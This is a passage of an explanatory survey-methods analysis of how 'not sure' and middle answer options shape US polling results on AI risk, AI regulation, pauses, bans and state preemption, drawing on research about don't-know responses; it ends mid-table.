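Monmouth's other questions are a slightly better guide to how many people a middle answer attracts. Monmouth asked the same 805 people whether thinking machines would help or hurt "human beings' quality of life", without offering a middle answer. Fifty-six percent said hurt, 34 percent said help, 6 percent volunteered that it depends and 4 percent didn't know. On the question about society, which did offer a middle answer, 46 percent chose it, 40 points more than volunteered one on quality of life.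 The two subjects are close, though not quite the same.

Monmouth also compares its result with a 1987 poll that asked the same question. In that poll, 39 percent said more harm, 20 percent said more good and 29 percent said equal amounts of both. The remaining 12 percent were presumably unsure. In 2015, 43 percent said equal amounts and 4 percent didn't know. Some people who would once have been unsure may have chosen the middle option instead, but different pollsters ran the two surveys, and opinion may have changed over 28 years.

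### Concerned, excited or both

Pew Research Center (2026) has the longest recent series with a middle answer. It asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally concerned and excited.

| Survey | More concerned | Equally concerned and excited | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
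| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

The question has no "Not sure" answer, so anyone without a feeling either way has to skip it or pick one of the three answers. "Equally" is the obvious choice. In the June 2026 survey, 14 percent were unsure about AI's effect on jobs. If the same share had no settled feeling about AI and all of them chose "equally", the share with truly mixed feelings would be 23 percent instead of 37. That is the extreme case, because people can usually say how they feel about something more easily than they can predict its effect on employment.

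Between December 2022 and August 2023, as chatbots became widely known, the share choosing the middle option fell by ten points and the share choosing "more concerned" rose by 14. People with no real view may have formed one, or people who had been torn may have become worried. The middle share has stayed between 36 and 38 percent since then, even though far more people now use AI. If most people choosing the middle option knew nothing about the subject, that share should have kept shrinking.

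### When "50 percent" means "no idea"

Pollsters can avoid a middle option by asking for a probability, but people who don't know can still answer 50. Surveys that asked for the chance of fairly unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer, had found a suspicious number of answers at exactly 50. In two studies, Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, found that when people could name any number, some used 50 to mean "fifty-fifty", or that they had no idea. When people chose from a list of explicit answers instead, the excess disappeared. Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002), in *What Number is "Fifty-Fifty"?*, treat the surplus answers as expressions of uncertainty and look for ways to redistribute them over the rest of the scale.

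GovAI's 2018 survey asked 573 Americans how likely it was that AI would cause widespread harm within ten years. They chose from a list of ranges, which should reduce the number of people who pick the middle because they do not know. But the middle range had the label "Equally likely as unlikely", which is close to "fifty-fifty", and it was the most common answer.

| Answer | Value GovAI assigned | Share |
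|---|---|---|
| Less than 5% | 2.5% | 11% |
| 5–20% | 12.5% | 16% |
| 20–40% | 30% | 16% |
| 40–60% | 50% | 19% |
| 60–80% | 70% | 12% |
| 80–95% | 87.5% | 8% |
| More than 95% | 97.5% | 8% |
| I don't know | – | 9% |

Among people who gave a range, the average estimate is 43.8 percent. Leaving out everyone who chose 40–60 percent, on the assumption that they meant "no idea", lowers the average only to 42.1, because it was already close to 50, the middle of that range.

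The median, the answer of the person in the middle of the ranking, is more sensitive. It lies in the 40–60 percent range when every answer counts, but drops to the 20–40 percent range if more than about one in six of the middle answers is removed. The middle range has 19 percent of the answers, while the equally wide ranges on either side average about 14 percent. The difference suggests that, very roughly, 5 or 6 points of the 19 are surplus. That is nearly three in ten of the middle answers, enough to move the median. This estimate assumes that opinion would otherwise decline smoothly across the scale, and perhaps many people did think the odds were about even.

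People who write 50 percent because they don't know can distort the average estimate of extinction risk, since many others would probably name a low number. Suppose that 80 people in 100 put the chance of extinction from AI at 2 percent and the other 20 have no idea and write 50. The average is 11.6 percent, almost six times the estimate of those with a view, while the median stays at 2. The people who didn't know account for 10 of those 11.6 points, so a pollster who published only the average would mostly be reporting their answers.

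## How do answer options change reported support for rules on frontier AI?

Majorities of Americans support safety standards and pre-release tests for powerful AI systems, whichever answer options pollsters offer. The options matter more for questions about who should regulate AI or whether to halt its development. When YouGov asked whether the federal government should block state AI laws, 30 percent said they were not sure, and neither side had a majority. Support for a ban on more powerful AI was 63 percent in one question and 21 percent in another from the same survey, because the two questions offered different alternatives to a ban.

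### The pause question of 2023

In April 2023, when YouGov was testing different wordings of its question about the six-month pause, Rethink Priorities also asked about the pause. YouGov's respondents could support it, oppose it or say they were unsure, while Rethink Priorities added a neutral answer.

| Poll | Support | Oppose | Neutral | Unsure | Support among people who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
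| YouGov, first poll, letter's argument | 69% | 13% | Not offered | about 18% | 84% |
| YouGov, second poll, no arguments | 57% | 22% | Not offered | about 21% | 72% |
| YouGov, second poll, letter's argument | 61% | 19% | Not offered | about 20% | 76% |
| YouGov, second poll, letter and critics | 60% | 20% | Not offered | about 20% | 75% |
| Rethink Priorities | 51% | 25% | 20% | 4% | 67% |

Excluding respondents who took no side narrows the gap between the highest and lowest support in these results only slightly, from 18 points to 17.

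The neutral answer seems to have attracted mainly people who would otherwise have said they were unsure. About a fifth of YouGov's respondents took no side, compared with 24 percent in the Rethink Priorities poll, where nearly all of those who took no side chose "neutral" rather than "don't know". When Rethink Priorities asked the same people whether a federal agency should regulate AI, it offered no neutral answer, and 9 percent said they didn't know, more than twice the share who said so about the pause.

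Drawing people to the middle could explain why support was lower in the Rethink Priorities poll, but not why opposition was higher. Opposition was 25 percent in that poll and about 20 percent across the three versions in YouGov's second poll, a difference probably too large to be chance. The two polls also differed in several other ways.

| | YouGov, version with critics | Rethink Priorities |
|---|---|---|
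| Who signed the letter | "More than 1,000 technology leaders" | "Some" technology leaders |
| Who argued against it | Unnamed critics | "Other technology leaders" |
| Sample | About 330 adult citizens from YouGov's own panel | 2,444 adults from the panel Prolific |
| Adjustment to match the population | Weights for demographics, party, voter registration and 2020 vote | A statistical model that estimates opinion in each demographic group and adds the groups up |

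Each of these differences could have changed the result. For example, opposing the pause may have seemed more respectable when technology leaders were on both sides. The two polls therefore can't show how much the neutral answer changed support.

A larger gap appeared on a question where unsure respondents could not have caused it. In January 2023, Monmouth University asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates drugs, and 55 percent were in favor and 41 percent opposed. Rethink Priorities used very similar wording and found 70 percent in favor, 21 percent opposed and 9 percent unsure. Even if everyone who was unsure had opposed the idea, support would still have been 15 points higher than in Monmouth's poll.

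YouGov also found that people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were much less likely to be unsure about the pause. They were at least as likely as Americans overall to support it, and more likely to oppose it. Frequent users therefore seem to have held firmer views on both sides, which is a reason not to assume that nearly all unsure respondents were potential supporters.

### More regulation, in general

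By 2026, most Americans wanted more regulation of AI. YouGov asked in the spring whether there should be more regulation of AI or less, and Annenberg asked in the summer whether the government had done too little or too much to regulate it.

| Answer | YouGov | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
|---|---|---|
| More regulation / government has done too little | 75% | 68% |
| No change / about the right amount | 9% | 22% |
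| Less regulation / government has done too much | 4% | 8% |
| Not sure | 11% | 1% |

Annenberg very likely did not display "not sure" here, judging by the 1 percent and the pattern of its other figures. The unsure share was between 7 and 33 percent on the questions about AI's future impact and about whether the federal government or the states should take the lead, but 1 percent or less on the other five AI questions. Even among people who had not used AI in the past month, only 2 percent gave no answer on regulation, while 15 percent were unsure about AI's impact on the country.

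Some people who would have been unsure may have chosen "about the right amount". In YouGov's poll, the "no change" and "not sure" answers add up to 20 percent, close to the 22 percent who told Annenberg that the government had done about the right amount. The match could be a coincidence, since someone can think the government has done enough so far and still want more rules in future.

Excluding respondents who are unsure widens the gap between the two polls from 7 points to 16. The share wanting more regulation rises to 85 percent in YouGov's poll but only to 69 percent in Annenberg's. If Annenberg has fewer "not sure" responses because unsure people chose its middle answer, these figures compare only the YouGov respondents who gave an opinion with nearly everyone in Annenberg's sample.

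Other polls that ask about a general goal also find large majorities. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll in which about 8 in 10 registered voters favored a careful approach to AI and about 2 in 10 preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China, so almost everyone chose one of those two answers. The same poll found little agreement on who should do the regulating. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) describes a later Fox News poll in which 77 percent said it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation.

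### Who should have the power to regulate

Agreement shrinks when pollsters ask which level of government should make the rules. In Annenberg's spring survey, 52 percent wanted the federal government to take the lead, 15 percent wanted the states to, and 33 percent were not sure. Among those who chose one or the other, 78 percent chose the federal government. A reader who saw only that figure would overestimate support for a federal lead, which barely half of all respondents endorsed.

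People can want the federal government to lead without wanting it to stop states from acting. Three organizations have asked whether it should stop states, using different answer options.

| Poll | Answers | For blocking states | Against | Not sure | Against, among opinion-holders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, spring 2026, adult citizens | Support or oppose the federal government blocking state AI laws | 31% | 40% | 30% | 56% |
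| Demand Progress, November 2025, likely voters | States should or should not be allowed to make their own AI laws | 35% | 52% | 12% | 60% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026, likely voters | States may regulate AI, may not, or may until Congress acts | 16% | 70% | 14% | 81% |

In YouGov's poll, either side could win if everyone had to choose. Opponents of blocking would need a third of the unsure to reach half the public, and supporters would need a little under two-thirds. Part of the difficulty may be the question's wording, because people who want strict AI laws have to say they oppose something. Someone answering quickly could easily choose the opposite of what they mean.

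*National AI Toplines* (2025) reports a poll by Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group that opposes blocking state AI laws. The poll described a bill in Congress that would prevent states from passing their own AI laws, then asked people to choose between two plain statements. That is easier to answer than YouGov's question, and polls of voters tend to find fewer unsure people anyway. The survey had earlier asked whether technology companies have too much influence over AI policy, which may have increased support for state laws.

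The 70 percent in the last row combines two answers. Twenty percent of likely voters wanted states to set their own rules, and 50 percent wanted states to regulate AI until Congress passes federal legislation. People who gave the second answer might well accept a federal law that replaces state ones. It is fair to count them as opponents of blocking state laws now, but not as opponents of a future federal law that would override those laws.

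Many respondents also dropped out of the Demand Progress survey. It surveyed 2,257 likely voters, but only 1,468 answered the last question, which was about whether states should still be free to act once a federal standard exists. The number fell with each question near the end, presumably because people gave up. On the last question, 56 percent wanted states to keep the right to add rules, 31 percent did not and 14 percent were not sure. These percentages exclude the people who had left the survey, nearly four times as many as chose "not sure".

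### Forced choices that include "not sure"

The AI Policy Institute, a research group that uses polls to argue for regulation, surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June 2026. The web version of its *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that voters preferred safety standards to a ban on more powerful AI by 66 percent to 21, and a ban to no regulation by 63 percent to 17. It calls these questions "forced choices", but the figures leave 13 percent of voters unaccounted for in the first and 20 percent in the second.

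Those people chose "Not sure", which the questionnaire in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) lists as a third answer to both questions, so neither is a forced choice in the usual sense. The institute's full report also shows the unsure share in its charts.

| Choice between two approaches | Stricter approach | Lighter approach | Not sure | Stricter approach, among opinion-holders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
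| Guardrails or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% | 91% |
| A ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 19% | 79% |
| A ban or guardrails | 21% | 66% | 13% | 24% |
| Required or voluntary review before release | 65% | 22% | 14% | 75% |
| Standards led by government or by companies | 62% | 24% | 14% | 72% |

The guardrails option required companies to build in safeguards against extreme risks, such as AI that helps make bioweapons or escapes human control. The ban made it illegal "for the time being" to build systems more powerful than existing ones, until research showed they would be safe.

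Support for the ban depends far more on the alternative offered than on how many voters are unsure. It falls by 42 points when guardrails replace "no regulation" as the other answer, while at most 19 percent of voters are unsure in either question. A headline saying that 63 percent of voters want to ban more powerful AI would be accurate for the question that offers "no regulation" but badly misleading for the one that offers guardrails.

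Some people who clicked "Not sure" probably had a clear opinion that neither answer matched. For example, a person who wants guardrails has no good answer when the choice is between a ban and no rules. The institute asked about local data centers in the same three pairings, and in both sets of questions the unsure share was highest when the most popular approach was not offered.

| Approach missing from the pair | Not sure, frontier AI | Not sure, data centers |
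|---|---|---|
| No regulation (least popular) | 13% | 15% |
| A ban | 14% | 20% |
| Guardrails (most popular) | 19% | 22% |

Some of these differences are within sampling error, but the order is the same for both subjects. Some people who answer "not sure" to a paired question therefore mean "neither", and removing the "not sure" answers discards their preference for something the pollster left out.

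The pairs also can't show exactly how many voters would choose guardrails from a list of all three approaches, which would take a question listing all three. At least 44 percent must have preferred guardrails in both of the pairs that included them, since 66 and 78 percent add up to 44 more than 100, and at most 66 percent did. The true figure is probably close to 66 percent, because few people preferred "no regulation" to guardrails.

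The September 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll comes closer to that design. It gave people four options for the pace of AI development. Thirty percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down. With that milder option available, a halt drew about half the support that the pause had drawn in YouGov's 2023 polls. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) combines the two groups and reports that nearly eight in ten favored slowing or stopping, but most of those people chose slowing.

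### Favor or oppose, after hearing both sides

The Program for Public Consultation explains an issue, presents arguments from both sides, and then accepts only "favor" or "oppose" as an answer. Its questionnaire for *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey of 1,202 adults that summer, follows this format.

One proposal would require new AI programs to pass a test before use if they make decisions with significant effects on people, such as who gets a loan or a job. Respondents first read several screens of background on AI and its risks. They then rated ten arguments, alternating between five for the proposal and five against, as convincing or unconvincing. Next they rated the proposal from 0, "not at all acceptable", to 10, "very acceptable", with 5 labelled "just tolerable". After that, they had to either favor or oppose it.

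Seventy-nine percent were in favor and 20 percent opposed, and the column for refusals and "don't know" shows zero. Yet at the start of the survey, 31 percent had said they had read or heard little or nothing about recent developments in AI. Some of them would surely have chosen "not sure" if the question had offered it and there had been no briefing.

Many respondents also had reason to feel torn. Eighty-four percent found it convincing that caution now is better than cleaning up a mess later, and 69 percent found it convincing that the tests would give federal officials too much power to insert their own bias. So at least 53 percent found both arguments convincing. Most of them presumably found one side stronger, and the final question records only which side.

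The 0-to-10 scale gives a rare view of how people in the middle divide when a pollster makes them choose.

| Group | Above 5 | Exactly 5 | Below 5 | Favor | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 70% | 15% | 15% | 79% | 20% |
| Republicans | 76% | 13% | 12% | 84% | 16% |
| Democrats | 70% | 15% | 15% | 81% | 19% |
| Independents | 52% | 25% | 23% | 63% | 37% |

If everyone above 5 favored the proposal and everyone below 5 opposed it, about 9 of the 15 percentage points in the middle went to "favor". Support would have been 82 percent if the middle had split in the same proportion as everyone else, and about 78 percent if it had split evenly. The actual figure, 79 percent, is closer to an even split. Independents were most often in the middle, and under the same assumption, slightly fewer than half of those in the middle went to "favor".

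The guessing theory predicts this pattern for people without an opinion, but ambivalent people might also answer this way after thinking hard. A rating of "just tolerable" isn't the same as "not sure", and some people on either side of the midpoint may have switched. Still, this evidence suggests that a forced choice doesn't split people in the middle in the same proportion as everyone else, or push them all to one side.

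Support was also stable. The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that support for the tests was 81 percent in 2024 and that support for government audits of programs already in use went from 77 to 78 percent. These are the final favor-or-oppose figures. For the tests, final support was 9 points higher than the share who rated the proposal above "just tolerable".

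The Program for Public Consultation's 2026 questionnaire for states and congressional districts dropped the arguments and the scale, so it can't show how many people were in the middle.

### Pre-release testing, safety standards and superintelligence

The table below lists polls on rules for advanced AI by sponsor and answer design. Where only the leading share is available, the last column gives the largest share that could have been unsure.

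| Poll and sponsor | Proposal | Answers | For | Against | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inquire, October 2026, Iowa / Ohio | Government safety testing before deployment | – | 85% / 87% | – | At most 15% / 13% |
| Inquire, October 2026, Iowa / Ohio | Safety measures even if the U.S. is not always first in AI | Choice between this and innovation first with fewer rules | 67% / 67% | 24% / 26% | About 9% / 7% |
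| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | Independent safety standards, even if they slow development | Support or oppose, by telephone | 86% | 9% | 5% |
| Bryson Gillette, September 2026 | Opposition to companies building superintelligent AI | – | 58% | – | At most 42% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | A bill requiring safety tests before release | Support, oppose or not sure, after both sides' arguments | 71% | 13% | 16% |
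| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Government tests for national security risks | Same | 59% | 23% | 18% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Safety standards shared with other countries | Same | 55% | 26% | 19% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | No AI smarter than humans until companies can show they can control it | Agree, disagree or not sure | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| Demand Progress, November 2025 | Minimum national safety standards before release | Choice between this and letting developers decide, or not sure | 86% | 7% | 8% |
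| Program for Public Consultation, summer 2025 | Government tests for AI that makes important decisions | Favor or oppose, after a briefing | 79% | 20% | 0% |

The Inquire figures come from *AI safety measures win over 70% of voters in Iowa and Ohio* (Stanciuc, 2026). Inquire is Republican pollster Rob Schmidt's firm, and its memo on the poll does not identify who paid for the survey. The poll covered about 500 likely voters in each state, and all ten safety measures it tested won at least 73 percent support. None of the proposals in the table would require AI developers to hold a license.

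The unsure share in the AI Policy Institute's survey varied with how it presented a proposal. When people only had to agree or disagree with a statement, 9 or 10 percent were unsure, compared with 15 to 20 percent when the question first gave supporters' and critics' arguments. The questions also covered different subjects, but a statement such as "There should be a guaranteed 'off switch' for the most powerful AI systems" gives people no reason to hesitate. It got 86 percent agreement, the highest in the survey. People also tend to agree with statements regardless of their content, so a low unsure share on such an item is weak evidence of a settled opinion.

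Poll results on superintelligence can depend heavily on how the question is framed. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a poll by the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette in which 58 percent of 1,000 registered voters opposed companies building AI smarter than humans at nearly everything. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 82 percent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. That condition probably accounts for much of the difference, because even people who hope to see superintelligence one day can accept it. The agree-or-disagree format may also have widened the gap.

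Support varied even when the AI Policy Institute kept the answer options the same. Three of its questions gave arguments from both sides and asked people whether they supported or opposed government review of advanced AI, with a "Not sure" option. Support was 59 percent for national security testing, 65 percent for a formal review process and 71 percent for a bill requiring safety tests before release. The unsure share stayed between 15 and 18 percent, so the 12-point spread in support came mainly from differences in opposition, which was lower where support was higher and ranged from 23 percent to 13 percent.

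### Which majorities survive if the unsure count as opponents

Counting every unsure person as opposed to a policy doesn't change the share of all respondents who support it. If that share is above half by more than the poll's margin of error, the policy still has majority support with this count.

In YouGov's poll, 75 percent supported more regulation in general. Majorities also supported safety standards and tests before release, at 59 to 87 percent depending on the question, and an off switch for the most powerful systems. Given a choice between required and voluntary review, 65 percent chose required review. Fifty-eight percent opposed companies building superintelligent AI, and they would be a majority even if everyone else in the sample were in favor.

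A forced-choice question needs a different check, because some respondents who expressed support might have said they were unsure if they had the option. The highest unsure share on any policy question in the AI Policy Institute's survey was 22 percent. If that many of the Program for Public Consultation's respondents had no view on testing AI programs and all of them said "favor", 57 percent would still be supporters. Separately, counting everyone who called the proposal "just tolerable" as an opponent leaves 70 percent in favor. Subtracting 22 points from the 68 percent in Annenberg's survey who say the government has done too little would leave 46 percent. But 22 percent is an extreme assumption for that question, since only 11 percent were unsure when YouGov asked about regulation. Subtracting 11 points leaves 57 percent.

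Other majorities are too thin to be secure:

- **Shared international standards.** Support was 55 percent, with a margin of error of 4.2 points. Among Republicans it was 49 percent, so the majority there disappears once the unsure count as opponents.
- **The 2023 pause.** The 57 to 61 percent in YouGov's second poll is a majority, but Rethink Priorities' 51 percent is too close to half to be sure of.
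- **Safety before innovation, among Iowa Republicans.** They chose safety measures over fewer rules by 50 percent to 39 in Inquire's poll, which is a clear lead but not a majority.
- **A federal lead on regulation.** Annenberg's 52 percent could be below half in the population.
- **State AI laws.** Fifty-two percent of Demand Progress's likely voters wanted states to be free to make them, with a margin of error of 2.4 points.

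Blocking state AI laws does not have majority support in any of these polls. A ban on building more powerful systems has majority support only when the alternative is no regulation, and it keeps 63 percent even if every unsure person is counted against it. When voters could choose guardrails instead, the ban would have lost 66 percent to 34 even if every unsure person had backed it.

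## Are results without the unsure better estimates of real opinion?

Removing the unsure gives a better estimate of public opinion if people who say "don't know" have no opinion, if people who give an answer do have one, and if the removal doesn't skew the result. Survey researchers have tested each of these assumptions, though not on AI and extinction. People who say "don't know" usually know less than others, but many still lean one way. Some people who give an answer are guessing or have barely thought about the subject. In one case that could be checked against an election, the poll without the undecided was wrong by about five points.

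On some questions, it is right to filter out people who have no real opinion. Schuman and Presser asked people about two bills that almost nobody could have heard of, and the opinions they gave carry no information about what the public wants. A pollster who could remove exactly the people who gave those opinions would keep all the real ones. By that reasoning, YouGov's figure of 55 percent concerned about AI and extinction among people with an opinion is a better estimate of real opinion than its 45 percent among everyone.

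Each premise has a different effect if it is wrong. If some of the unsure have opinions, dropping them loses data, but the percentages stay right as long as those people divide like everyone else. If some of the remaining respondents are guessing, the result is still too close to 50 percent. If the unsure lean differently from the rest, the result without them is off by an amount that nobody can calculate from that result alone.

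### Do people who say "don't know" have no opinion?

In their 2002 paper, Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues tested whether a no-opinion answer removes guessers or leads people with opinions to withhold them. They used nine experiments from three household surveys that offered a no-opinion answer to only some people. The option appealed most to people who had little education, answered in secret instead of aloud, put little effort into the interview, or had already answered many questions.

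Tiredness easily explains the effect of question order, but the effect is hard to explain if only people without opinions choose the option, because someone with no view on an issue at question 50 would also have had none at question 5. The other patterns are weaker evidence. People with less schooling may know less about the issues, and people answering in secret may be avoiding effort or may feel free to admit ignorance.

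Krosnick and his colleagues then checked whether people gave the same answer when asked again later, and whether answers changed when the researchers altered the question in a way that should matter to anyone with a real view. If the "don't know" option had drawn away people who were guessing, the remaining answers should have been steadier and more responsive than those from people who weren't offered it. They were no better on either measure, so the people it drew away would apparently have given answers about as good as everyone else's.

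This is good evidence that most of them could have answered, but it can't rule out a minority of guessers. Suppose the option draws off 15 percent of a sample, the average in Elkjær and Wlezien's online experiment, and a third of those people, or 5 percent of the sample, would have guessed. If guessers gave the same answer twice half the time, and everyone else did so 80 percent of the time, the guessers would lower overall consistency by less than two percentage points. A survey would need more than 11,000 people in each half to have a good chance of detecting that drop.

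Questions of fact allow a stricter test because answers can be checked. If people who choose "don't know" often have some knowledge, they should do better than chance when that option is removed. On a question with four answers, if 20 percent of the sample guess blindly instead of choosing "don't know", the share answering correctly rises by 5 points through luck alone.

In a test reported in 2011, the political scientists Robert Luskin and John Bullock encouraged some people to say "don't know" and discouraged others. On multiple-choice questions, discouraging it produced many more right answers, but lucky guesses accounted for most of the increase. On open questions, where guessing hardly helps, the increase was real but small. Sturgis, Allum and Smith (2008), in *An experiment on the measurement of political knowledge in surveys*, asked people who had answered "don't know" for their best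 guess, and the guesses were statistically no better than chance. Jessee (2015), in *"Don't Know" Responses, Personality, and the Measurement of Political Knowledge*, concluded from a statistical model of such answers that "don't know" indicates less knowledge than even a wrong answer.

*Experimenting with a 'Third Way' in Political Knowledge Estimation* (Miller and Orr, 2008) reports a web experiment with three versions of a political knowledge test, which encouraged "don't know" answers, discouraged them or left out the option. Estimated knowledge was highest without the option. This could mean that some people who choose "don't know" do know the answer, but lucky guesses would also raise scores.

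The other result is harder to dismiss. Brown and Pope (2021), in *Mechanical Turk and the "Don't Know" Option*, repeated Luskin and Bullock's test online and got the same result from a large academic election survey and from Google Surveys. But on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small tasks for pay, respondents did choose "don't know" on questions they knew something about. Brown and Pope think these workers have learned to avoid errors because of attention checks and other quality controls. Rethink Priorities' AI polls and Elkjær and Wlezien's experiment used samples from Prolific, which also pays people for each study, so their respondents may have learned the same caution. The effect is probably weaker for opinion questions, though, because they have no wrong answers.

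Most of the evidence from factual questions therefore suggests that people who answer "don't know" really don't know. But people can have opinions about subjects they know little about. A person who can't name the chief justice may still dislike the Supreme Court, and a person who knows nothing about how AI works may still be afraid of it. The difference between not knowing and having no opinion is larger on AI and extinction, because nobody knows the odds, and someone who has read a great deal about them may be the most reluctant to choose an answer.

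Both sets of findings make sense if knowing one's opinion is a matter of degree, which is the idea behind the threshold model in Graham (2021), *"We Don't Know" Means "They're Not Sure"*. In this kind of model, each person has some level of confidence in an answer and says "don't know" when it falls below a personal threshold. Some people below the threshold have no view, and others have a lean they don't consider firm enough to report.

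People differ in how sure they need to be before they give an opinion. In *What women "don't know"*, the magazine The Argument describes research suggesting that women hold themselves to a higher standard than men. One study it cites found a larger gap between men's and women's political knowledge on multiple-choice questions, where people could choose "I don't know", than on open-ended ones. So if a man and a woman are equally inclined to worry about AI and equally unsure, he may give an opinion while she answers "don't know". A result without the unsure would then count his worry but not hers.

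### Do the people who remain have real opinions?

Graham's main finding is a problem for filtering, because when many people say "don't know" to a question, those who do answer tend to be less sure of their answers. Across 161 questions from 11 surveys conducted between 1993 and 2019, the "don't know" share explained about half the variation in how confident the other respondents were. The pattern is most reliable for comparing similar questions. In a set about two recent presidents and ten contenders for the 2020 Democratic nomination, the "don't know" share explained more than 90 percent of the variation.

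YouGov's sixteen questions about possible results of AI are a similar set, and many more people were unsure about human extinction than about AI replacing jobs. If Graham's rule applies here, the people who chose a level of concern about extinction are on average less sure of their answer than those who chose one about jobs. Removing the unsure would then make the extinction result look more definite, even though the remaining respondents are unusually hesitant.

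When asked how sure they are of their opinions, most people say they are sure of nearly all of them. In Elkjær and Wlezien's experiment, 98 percent called themselves sure on abortion, 84 percent on the capital gains tax and 79 percent on the estate tax. The order of the issues is plausible, but the shares are much too high for the question to identify everyone without a real view.

Even people who say they are completely certain may not hold firm opinions. Graham (2022), in *Measuring Misperceptions?*, looked at people who said they were 100 percent certain of something false about climate change, the side effects of vaccines or the death toll of COVID-19, and found that their answers changed substantially over time. The finding doesn't transfer directly to questions about concern, because an attitude such as worry may be steadier than a belief about facts. But it does suggest that a pollster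 can't turn a filtered result into a count of firm opinions by also asking people how sure they are.

Asking how much people have thought about a subject seems to better separate those with real opinions from those without. Cobb and Nance (2011), in *The Consequences of Measuring Non-Attitudes about Foreign Trade Preferences*, surveyed 663 adults in North Carolina online in October 2010. Only 17 percent said they thought about trade often or a lot, and 51 percent said rarely or never, even though the state had lost about 380,000 manufacturing jobs since the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) took effect and an election was weeks away.

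Cobb and Nance then asked whether people favored more agreements like NAFTA, with "neutral" as an option. About three-quarters of those who never thought about trade chose "neutral", as did more than 60 percent of those who rarely thought about it. By a rough calculation from these figures, people who rarely or never thought about trade still made up about a third of those who took a side. Removing the neutral answers would therefore have left many opinions from people who had barely thought about the issue.

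### Who is left out, and does it matter?

Even if every remaining answer reflected a real opinion, results without the unsure would mislead if those people leaned another way. *The Two Faces of Public Opinion* (Berinsky 1999) examined this possibility using a question from the 1992 National Election Study, an academic survey of Americans. The question was whether the federal government should make sure that black and white children attended school together. Interviewers first used a full filter, asking whether people had been concerned enough about the question to favor a side. About 35 percent gave no opinion, and 49.4 percent of the rest supported federal action.

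Berinsky suspected that some opponents had claimed to have no opinion because they feared looking racist. He tested this with two linked equations that used age, race, education, income and other characteristics, one to predict whether a person would answer and the other to predict which side the person would take. The model estimated that people who were more willing to answer than these characteristics predicted also tended to favor integration more than predicted. The correlation was strong, at 0.75, and after correcting for it Berinsky put support at 35.9 percent.

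That is a very large correction. If the corrected figure of 35.9 percent describes the whole sample, only about one in ten of the people who gave no opinion would have supported federal action, compared with about half of those who answered. The survey has no data on what the first group thought, so the estimate depends entirely on the model.

Berinsky therefore chose a case with a known outcome, the 1989 election for mayor of New York. David Dinkins, who was black, led Rudolph Giuliani, who was white, by 14 to 18 points in polls taken days before the vote. He won by less than two points. In a poll that ended the day before the election, 45.9 percent of registered voters supported Dinkins, 35.4 percent supported Giuliani and 14 percent were undecided.

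| Estimate | Dinkins's share of the vote for the two main candidates |
|---|---|
| Poll, with the undecided removed | 56.4% |
| Berinsky's model, uncorrected | 55.3% |
| Berinsky's model, corrected for silence | 51.8% |
| Election result | 51.2% |

Removing the undecided amounts to assuming that 56.4 percent of them would vote for Dinkins. But if everyone else voted as they had told the pollster, and every undecided person voted for one of the two men, only about 21 percent of the undecided chose him.

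Undecided answers may not explain the whole error. Undecided people are less likely to vote, and if more than about 40 percent of them stayed home, Dinkins would have finished above 51.2 percent even if all the undecided people who did vote had chosen Giuliani. In that case, some people who named a candidate must have changed their minds, misled the pollster or stayed home themselves. The corrected estimate is also only one success, in an election where race made it unusually awkward to answer honestly.

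AI and extinction is a much less awkward subject, so people probably rarely hide their opinions about it on purpose. Some may worry about sounding like a science-fiction fan if they say they are concerned, or careless if they say they aren't, but neither answer is very shameful, and most AI polls take place online without an interviewer.

But people can be left out of a result without hiding an opinion. Berinsky's later book, *Silent Voices* (2004), uses "exclusion bias" to mean the loss of the preferences of people who say they don't know where they stand. The loss is greatest among groups that say "don't know" most often. Laurison (2015) found in *The willingness to state an opinion* that people with lower incomes are more likely to withhold a political opinion, even after accounting for education and cognitive ability. Laurison's explanation is that income affects whether people feel entitled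 to have political opinions. Some of the low-income people who told YouGov they were not sure about AI may have felt that the question was for experts.

The same problem can affect background questions that have nothing to do with policy. Analysts often delete people who answer "not sure" or "prefer not to say" to these questions. Krell, in *Silent Identities*, found that such people's policy views differed from other people's, so deleting them changes the results on policy as well.

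The most relevant group for AI is people who don't use it. In YouGov's second poll of April 2023, 37 percent of them were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 63 percent of regular users. The two groups were almost equally concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity, at 69 and 70 percent, so non-users weren't simply less worried in general. Age may explain part of the gap, because younger people use AI more, and 60 percent of adults under 30 were concerned about AI, compared with 30 percent of people aged 65 and over.

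Suppose a poll interviews 1,000 non-users and 1,000 regular users, and among those who take a side, 37 percent of one group and 63 percent of the other are concerned. Suppose also that non-users are three times as likely as regular users to be unsure, the same ratio Annenberg's summer 2026 survey found between non-users and heavy users.

| | Non-users | Regular users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviewed | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
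| Answer "Not sure" | 300 | 100 | 400 |
| Take a side | 700 | 900 | 1,600 |
| Say they are concerned | 259 | 567 | 826 |

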